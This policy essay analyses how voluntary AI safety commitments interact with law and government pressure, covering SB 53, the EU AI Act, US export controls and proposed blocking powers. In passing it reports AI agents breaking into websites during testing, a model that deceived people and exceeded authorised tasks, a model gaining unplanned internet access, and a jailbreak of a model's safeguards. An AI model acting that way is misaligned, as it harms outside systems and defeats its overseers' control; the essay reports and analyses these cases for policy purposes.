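SB 53 goes further by making developers answerable for their own safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that even this narrower law lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. One of the lost provisions required regular outside audits.

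The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act lists what the framework must cover, such as how the company sets risk thresholds, uses outside evaluators and protects model weights, but it does not specify the thresholds.

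Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test any model above a certain capability before release. In 2025, skipping the test would have broken a voluntary promise, but since January 2026 California's attorney general has been able to sue the developer for up to $1 million for skipping it. The attorney general can also take action if the developer makes a materially false statement about how well it follows its framework, though the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and in good faith.

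The developer can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It could therefore remove the promise of outside tests, release the model a day later and publish its reasons the following month. The attorney general can ask whether the developer followed its framework but has no power under the Act to reject a bad one, so California's version lacks the approval step in Ayres and Braithwaite's.

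In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity risk, without safeguards against misalignment that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. If the framework had been purely voluntary, the dispute would have ended there. Under SB 53 a court could settle it, but only if the attorney general brings a case, because the Act doesn't let a watchdog sue.

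No penalty under SB 53 seems to be public so far. The state's main action against OpenAI relies on older and broader law. The Act did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, has called its narrowness a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). After the break-in, OpenAI had reason to want its competitors to bear the same costs.

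New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

### The EU code of practice

In the European Union, the AI Act imposes legal duties first, and the voluntary code explains one way to meet them. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025 to every such provider, whether or not it signs the code.

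The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the detail of the EU AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the code requires extensive measures against it. A signatory must also write a safety and security framework and give the AI Office each update.

A company that signs the code can rely on it to show that it meets its duties, at least until formal European standards exist. The Commission can also take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, and has warned that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information. Meta refused to sign, so it has to convince the Commission by other means that it meets its duties. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

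A signatory that breaks the code does not automatically break the Act. If it promised to test a model one way but tested it equally well another way, it might still satisfy Article 55. But it would have to prove that, and it would find it awkward to argue that measures it had publicly accepted as reasonable were unnecessary.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
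| Basic duty | Write, publish and follow a framework | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Who decides how strict the promises are | The company | The company, subject to the duty in the Act |
| Who enforces | The attorney general | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Penalties possible from | January 2026 | August 2026 |
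| Penalties known by early December 2026 | None | None |

The maximum penalties differ greatly. California's is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every 11 minutes at the revenue rate it reported in May, while a fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be about $1.4 billion. California's fine alone is unlikely to outweigh the gain from releasing a major model a month early. But a finding that a company broke its own safety rules could cost it much more through lost business, insurance and other lawsuits.

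Gardhouse and colleagues worry that companies' discretion and their role in writing standards could weaken the constraints in Europe's AI Act. The Commission has had the power to impose fines for only four months, so there is little evidence yet on whether it will challenge a signatory that does the minimum.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Governments can also get companies to comply without any rule, by hinting at powers that exist for other purposes. The clearest case in AI is from June 2026, when the US government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

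According to reports from the time, the controls arose from a June dispute over a suspected jailbreak. Some later accounts describe them as punishment for Anthropic's refusal to give the government unrestricted access to its models. The argument about unrestricted military use was a February dispute with the Pentagon, which Semafor's *US ends ban on exports of Anthropic’s advanced AI* (2026) treats separately.

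| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the related Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive told the White House that users could get around Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | Officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model, then the Commerce Department imposed export controls |
| 26 June | The department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
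| 30 June | The department lifted the remaining controls |

*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico report based mostly on anonymous officials and people close to the company, gives two accounts of what happened on 12 June. Officials said they spent hours urging Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that he asked for more time and made no commitment. They called the controls "a last resort". A person close to Anthropic said officials made no such request and only set a 90-minute deadline, without giving details of the threat. In both accounts, the government wanted the model offline, Anthropic had not agreed, and the order came within hours.

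The order barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that, to comply, the company had to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic had seen only a narrow technique, in which someone asked Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and it said other public models could find the same flaws. Officials had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and considered them proof. Outsiders have not been able to settle who was right about the danger, because the government published no technical case.

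The order was binding, but the process around it was very unlike ordinary regulation. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The legal basis is also uncertain because the model stayed on American servers. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that regulators and companies still struggle to define an export when foreigners use a model through the cloud.

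The government let Anthropic restore its models after the company made new promises. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The company made these seemingly voluntary commitments while the government was blocking its main product.

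The threat also affected a company that had received no order. The government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI complied, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the government picking his customers. The limited release came on the same day that the controls on Mythos were eased, two weeks after Anthropic had shown what could happen to a company that refused.

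Officials have since made the threat explicit. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and a vice chair of the White House AI task force, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, according to Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026). Michael is also responsible for how developers report incidents to the task force, which has told companies to notify the government of incidents immediately. No new statute backs that demand, but developers may not treat it as optional after what happened in June.

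This case has the base and the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but almost none of the middle. The government went from phone calls to shutting down a product used around the world, with no warning letter, fine or hearing in between. Skipping steps can work quickly, and Baldwin and Black's point about catastrophic risks is a reason to want an overseer who can do it. But a company cannot plan around a rule that officials have not written down, and there is no obvious way to correct a wrong decision. The US government and Britain's AISI had also tested Fable before its release. A developer might reasonably wonder what it gains from volunteering for tests if passing them protects it so little.

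Anthropic responded by asking for more law. It said government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statutory process with clear and fair rules.

### Do enforceable promises become weaker promises?

Once a company can be fined for breaking a promise, its lawyers have a reason to narrow the promise. If they succeed, every company can comply without making anyone safer. Downs and colleagues described the same problem with treaties. SB 53 seems especially vulnerable to it because the law lets each company choose most of what it promises.

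In December 2025, Anthropic responded to the Act by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The company can now set ambitious goals in the policy and put the commitments it accepts liability for in the framework. California could fine Anthropic for breaching the framework but probably not, under SB 53, for breaching the voluntary policy, though deception law might still apply to the policy.

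This separation is some evidence for the objection, because a law meant to make voluntary promises enforceable does not cover the most prominent one. The separation also has a benefit, because if Anthropic had to put everything into one enforceable text, its lawyers might have removed the ambitious parts, and researchers would have learned less about how the company thinks.

But the objection doesn't explain most of the weakening so far. Anthropic softened its original promise to pause in October 2024, and OpenAI added its clause on rivals in April 2025, both before SB 53 was law. Anthropic dropped the rest of its pause promise in February 2026, but that promise was in its voluntary policy, which the Act gave it little reason to weaken. Competition seems to have been enough to cause these changes. The objection better fits xAI's decision in June 2026 to replace its numerical limit on dishonest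 answers with general criteria. By then a breach could have led to a fine in California, and European fines were two months away, but xAI gave no reason for the change.

The law has also not ensured that the public can check revisions to the compliance framework. Zhu found that the framework's change log describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal, so readers have only Anthropic's description of what changed. Anthropic promises in the framework to provide a change log with justifications within 30 days of any material update, in almost the same words as the Act. California's attorney general could presumably demand the old versions, but the public can compare less here than for the voluntary policy, for which Anthropic publishes marked-up copies.

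A legislature can limit the problem by setting a minimum standard that applies whatever a company promises. The EU has partly done this. A provider that weakens its framework must still satisfy Article 55, and the AI Office can require changes if it doesn't. California imposes no equivalent duty. Its attorney general can hold a company to what it wrote, so the law's value depends heavily on companies continuing to make commitments worth enforcing.

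### Federal attempts to override state laws

Much of the American law behind voluntary AI rules comes from states, and the federal government has repeatedly tried to override it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Late that year, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

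In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. Under the order, states with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks later. To remove the law, the administration needs a court to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or Congress to override it. Congress had not done so by early December 2026.

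California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed the first three federal attempts, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He also joined attorneys general from both parties in asking Congress to regulate large AI models itself. The two positions are consistent because most states object less to federal rules than to losing their own laws and getting nothing in return.

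Companies fairly complain that three states with different definitions and deadlines can make a developer file three reports on one incident, and a single national law would be simpler. But the effect of a federal override depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress overrode SB 53 without a substitute, every framework written to comply with it would become a voluntary promise again. A broadly worded override might also stop states from using their consumer protection laws against AI companies, which would remove the basis for the October lawsuits. Even an override that never passes can weaken self-regulation while it is pending, because a company that expects state law to disappear has less reason to behave well to avoid it.

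## Blocking releases and reaching companies that refuse

California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but SB 53 gives the state no power to keep a dangerous model off the market. People who want a government to have that power usually rely on four premises:

1. Stopping a model can cost its developer a great deal.
2. The developer itself decides whether its model is dangerous enough to stop.
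3. Rivals gain when one developer holds back.
4. One company that refuses to take part may be enough to cause the harm.

They conclude that someone other than the developer must be able to order a model stopped, and that the order must bind companies that never agreed to it. This argument applies to stopping models and has little bearing on who should write standards or investigate incidents. Each of its premises also holds only some of the time.

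### Cost and self-judgement

The cost depends on what the developer stops and for how long. At the revenue rate it reported in May 2026, Anthropic took in about $3.9 billion a month. Customers would keep paying for older models while a new one was held back, so if the new model would add 10% to revenue, a month's delay would cost roughly $390 million. Investors can add to the pressure to release. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how, shortly before they hoped to list their shares, both companies were trying to persuade Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe enough.

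Developers often have less drastic options than withholding a model. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks but still planned a broad release, at first limiting the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. The first premise is therefore true mainly of dangers that a company cannot fix or contain within a few weeks.

There is good evidence that companies struggle to judge their own failures impartially. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a German website and used it as a message board for each other. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew for weeks and kept it quiet. In October the company fired three employees, one of whom believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The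 employee's account is one side of a dispute, and neither case was about a release. A developer also usually knows more about its model than anyone else, and an outside judge can be wrong too, as Anthropic believes officials were about Fable 5.

### Rivals and holdouts

The payoff tables earlier showed why a company may skip a precaution that its rivals also skip. Anthropic's plans suggest how much this matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive announced that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the next one. He also asked for a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic apparently accepts a wait four to six times as long if its competitors have to wait too. The 14-day wait is only a trial, so the company may extend it, but the gap is what we would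 expect if the third premise is true.

Competition for staff can also spread restraint without a law. Amodei tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. The blogger thezvi, who quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The mechanism probably works better for practices that attract staff, such as funding a safety team well, than for giving up a release.

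The fourth premise depends on the kind of harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is about 11%. If five of them sign a pledge and each cut their risk to 0.2%, while the sixth refuses, the total falls to about 3%. The sixth developer then accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining risk, but the pledge has removed nearly three-quarters of the original risk.

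Misuse works differently because an attacker can choose which model to use. If five models refuse to help make a pathogen and an equally capable sixth will help, the attacker uses the sixth, and the pledge has achieved almost nothing. The pledge would help more if the sixth model were a year behind, since defenders would have that year to prepare.

The full argument applies only when a danger is expensive to fix, the developer has reason to doubt it, a rival is close behind, and one careless company can do most of the damage. A case of voluntary restraint counts against the argument only if it happened under similar conditions.

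### The biologists' pause of 1974–75

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, writing as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The committee feared that such bacteria might escape and infect people. It had no power to enforce the pause, but Berg later recalled that scientists universally observed it.

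The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume in laboratories with containment that matched the risk. They still advised against a few experiments.

This case is impressive because scientists compete hard to be first. But many of the field's leaders were among those who asked for the pause, so they were giving up their own experiments, and no rival had a head start. Nobody had a product to sell yet, and most of the laboratories depended on public funders that could have withdrawn their money.

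Those funders soon made the rules firmer. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that bound its grant holders but not companies using their own money. A year later Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a carrier for DNA before the NIH had certified it. The team was racing other groups to clone the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. It destroyed the material and started again. One breach proves little, but this one happened when the potential rewards had grown, even though NIH funding by then depended on following the rules.

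### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

The AI cases are closer to the argument's conditions. Axios reported that on 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. On 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. When it resumed, frontier training had no live internet access, and a central system could halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

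OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

| Case | Who decided | How long | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Leading scientists, through a national academy | About seven months for most experiments | Delayed research |
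| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks | Some training time |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | 11 days | All work on its most capable models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | A planned release |
| Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks | A later start to training |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against the argument. The company evaluated its own model and chose not to release it despite a close race, which weakens any claim that a company will never do this without an order. But OpenAI gave up less than it may seem, because it had a replacement within about two months. It also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product. A harder test would be whether a company holds back a model that customers would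 love and that endangers only outsiders.

The two training pauses were short, and each dealt with a problem inside the company. OpenAI could restart when it chose, without any outsider agreeing that the problem was solved. By then California's attorney general was investigating it over the Hugging Face break-in, so it was under some legal pressure to show restraint.

Anthropic's delay differs because no incident prompted it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January to improve security and alignment, while smaller research runs continued. Anthropic says it may delay further if its safeguards are not ready in January. A further delay would be a more informative test than the first six weeks, particularly because the company has dropped its earlier promise to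 pause.

All of these pauses had a foreseeable end, such as a conference, a repair or a date. None was a case of a company stopping indefinitely because nobody knew how to make a model safe.

### The NSA's request on cryptography

In the second half of 2026 the US government asked, but did not order, AI companies to pause research on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected in this area. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

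The NSA's request allowed some research to continue. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of German and British reports, the NSA asked the companies to restrict the research to tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency. The request followed a discovery that the companies have not published. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate danger.

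On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic responded in a joint public statement, published by Anthropic (2026), confirming that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and decided not to publish their methods. They announced no pause and argued that testing gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

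AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) presents the statement as apparent confirmation that the tests continue. VandeHei writes only that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. Calling this a refusal would be premature, because the companies may have narrowed the work to small teams, as the NSA wanted. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, which is a weakness of any private request.

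The government got a lot by asking, including early warning of a serious vulnerability, months of secrecy and a say in what to disclose. Eight technology companies then backed its call to move to newer encryption. But the companies wanted most of these things too, because they depend on the same encryption. The pause was the part of the request that conflicted with their view of what was useful, and there is no public sign that they agreed to it. The companies' reasons for continuing and the NSA's reasons for wanting a pause may both be good, but without an order there was no procedure for deciding between them.

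According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reminded the companies that they had promised in the White House Accord to act responsibly. The Accord contains nothing specific about cryptography, so he was relying on this general promise.

The government's other requests may be harder to decline. VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" before release, and compares the process to a secret regulatory regime, but does not name the models or the legal basis. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing, but companies that watched officials take Fable 5 offline in June might not rely on that. If the report is right, the government already has something close to conduct power over American developers, with no published criteria and no obvious way to appeal.

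### Meta and the developers of open-weight models

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Fourteen months later Meta signed the White House Accord, which requires less and which no regulator enforces. Companies that can choose among schemes will tend to join the least burdensome ones, so a long list of signatories may mostly show that a pledge is easy to keep.

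The Act still applied to Meta after its refusal because, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, it covers any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Meta can now avoid the Act only by staying out of that market. The licence for its Llama 4 models, for example, withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU.

National pledges have even less influence on foreign developers that publish their models' weights. No Chinese company signed the White House Accord, and the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments have not published the frameworks they promised. A developer that gives its weights away may have few customers or assets abroad for a foreign government to threaten.

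Binding law can help only partly. The EU Act exempts many open models from some of its duties, but not open models with systemic risk. The Commission could order one of these withdrawn, but could not recall copies people had already downloaded. A government can also restrict users. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a US bill that would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices. The ban would protect federal offices but would not stop a criminal from running the model at home.

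Controls on computer chips apply earlier, by making it harder to train such a model at all, but they don't stop every chip either. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips that allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed.

The fourth premise is therefore a stronger argument for binding power within a country than for relying on national law alone. A national law can bind a domestic company that would never have signed a pledge, but reaching a foreign company takes an agreement with its government.

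### What the EU AI Office can order

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has the clearest power over general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to meet its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply, and the provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

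The Commission may first open what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If an evaluation finds that a model gives real help with cyberattacks, and the provider offers to add a monitor and restrict access, the Commission can accept this voluntary commitment and make it legally binding on that company by a formal decision, without a new statute. This gives the Commission one of the middle steps that the American government lacked in June.

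These powers mostly apply to models on the EU market, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches that market. They may therefore not cover a model that breaks out of a test environment in California and isn't available in Europe. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that governments have the technical expertise and money to oversee AI agents effectively.

### Proposals for an American power to block models

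None of the American proposals had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most ambitious. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The table adds two narrower bills and Amodei's outline.

| Proposal | What the government could stop | Who would test models |
|---|---|---|
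| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Any advanced model released without approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Release of an unacceptably dangerous model; growth in capabilities beyond set limits | Government evaluators inside companies |
| American AI Security Act | Release, until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations | The NSA |
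| AI Kill Switch Act | A system in use, after an incident | No testing scheme; companies report incidents |
| Amodei's outline | Release, training or internal use | Government agencies or approved third parties |

The bills differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer needs approval, so a slow regulator keeps the model off the market. The FRONTIER Act puts more of the burden on the government. In the version introduced in July, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development only if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such a risk would be hard to prove for a model nobody has used yet. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and the developer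 could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

A law's details also determine whether it would cover the incidents that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Kill Switch Act applies to systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill would probably not have covered that breach because the agents used an unreleased model in a test.

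Its fines for defying an emergency order are up to $20 million a day, about a sixth of the roughly $129 million a day that Anthropic takes in at its May rate. A developer whose banned model earned more than the fine could in theory pay it and still profit, unless a court also ordered the developer to stop.

The SAFE AI Act would come closer to covering internal risks, because evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft had one Republican backer.

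Amodei's outline is similar in scope. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) details its five principles. Companies would have to assess risks before training or using a frontier model, and independent evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees. Authorities could follow a clear procedure to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk or lacked the safeguards its capabilities called for. The fifth principle is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

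California may act first. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from the governor that would let the state order a model shut down in an emergency and cap the computing power a company devotes to automated AI research. The legislature was due to return on 7 December.

### Capture, delay and China

Critics of these proposals worry about regulatory capture, in which the largest companies write the rules. A licence that takes 50 lawyers to obtain is a nuisance for Google but may put a start-up out of business. There is some evidence of companies trying to shape the rules. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges that it would arguably have made dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were, and reads it as business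 interests winning out over safety.

That draft would have captured the regulator by making it weak, which is more a reason for a stronger law than for no law. Thresholds can also protect small companies. The Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Voluntary standards are open to capture too, since the companies write most of them. Officials may also use a blocking power against a company they dislike, but published criteria and a right to appeal reduce that danger.

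Delay is a more serious objection. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine a provider of general-purpose models until August 2026. In the United States, the sponsors of one 269-page draft split it into 11 bills because a single bill might have gone to eight committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes the draft's co-author, Jay Obernolte, calling the process "frustratingly slow". Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

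*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) argues that AI could go from a toy to something transformative in the years Congress takes to act. This supports using voluntary measures in the meantime, and also passing a general power early and leaving the technical thresholds to an agency, because a legislature that waits for a clear emergency will be too late. The SAFE AI Act does some of this by making emergency halting orders available almost immediately.

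The third objection is that American rules would help China. President Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition and has resisted anything that might hinder it, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The objection is strong against a long national pause that China does not join, but weaker against blocking one defective model or requiring a 30-day review that overlaps with a company's own final tests. Developing models faster also does little for a country if those models are easy to steal. Anthropic said one reason for its delay was to better protect its models' weights, and a law that forced every developer to secure its weights might preserve an American lead better than an extra month of training.

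### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

A regulator with all the legal powers it needs can still achieve little if it cannot assess what it regulates. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six systems of AI oversight and rates the US Food and Drug Administration's accountability as strong, partly because the agency can recall medical devices and withdraw their authorisation. But most of the AI devices it has authorised do one narrow job, and its reviewers can still assess how well they do it. A regulator of frontier models would often be less sure what it was assessing, especially when the models can detect tests. The ratings are one person's judgement, though the point about reviewers seems sound.

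New York City's Local Law 144 failed at a much simpler task. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen job applicants with certain automated tools to get an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day can count as a separate violation.

To test compliance, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as an applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

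The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides whether its tool meets that definition. A company that has a recruiter glance at the software's ranking can conclude that the law does not apply and publish nothing. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The second premise of the argument for binding power thus held under a binding law, because the city let each company decide whether the law applied to it.

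The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years. When it checked 32 companies itself, it found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the right department.

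Complaints were a poor way to find violations because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. They would work even worse for frontier AI, where people outside a company often don't know that a model exists until the company releases it or it breaks into a computer system.
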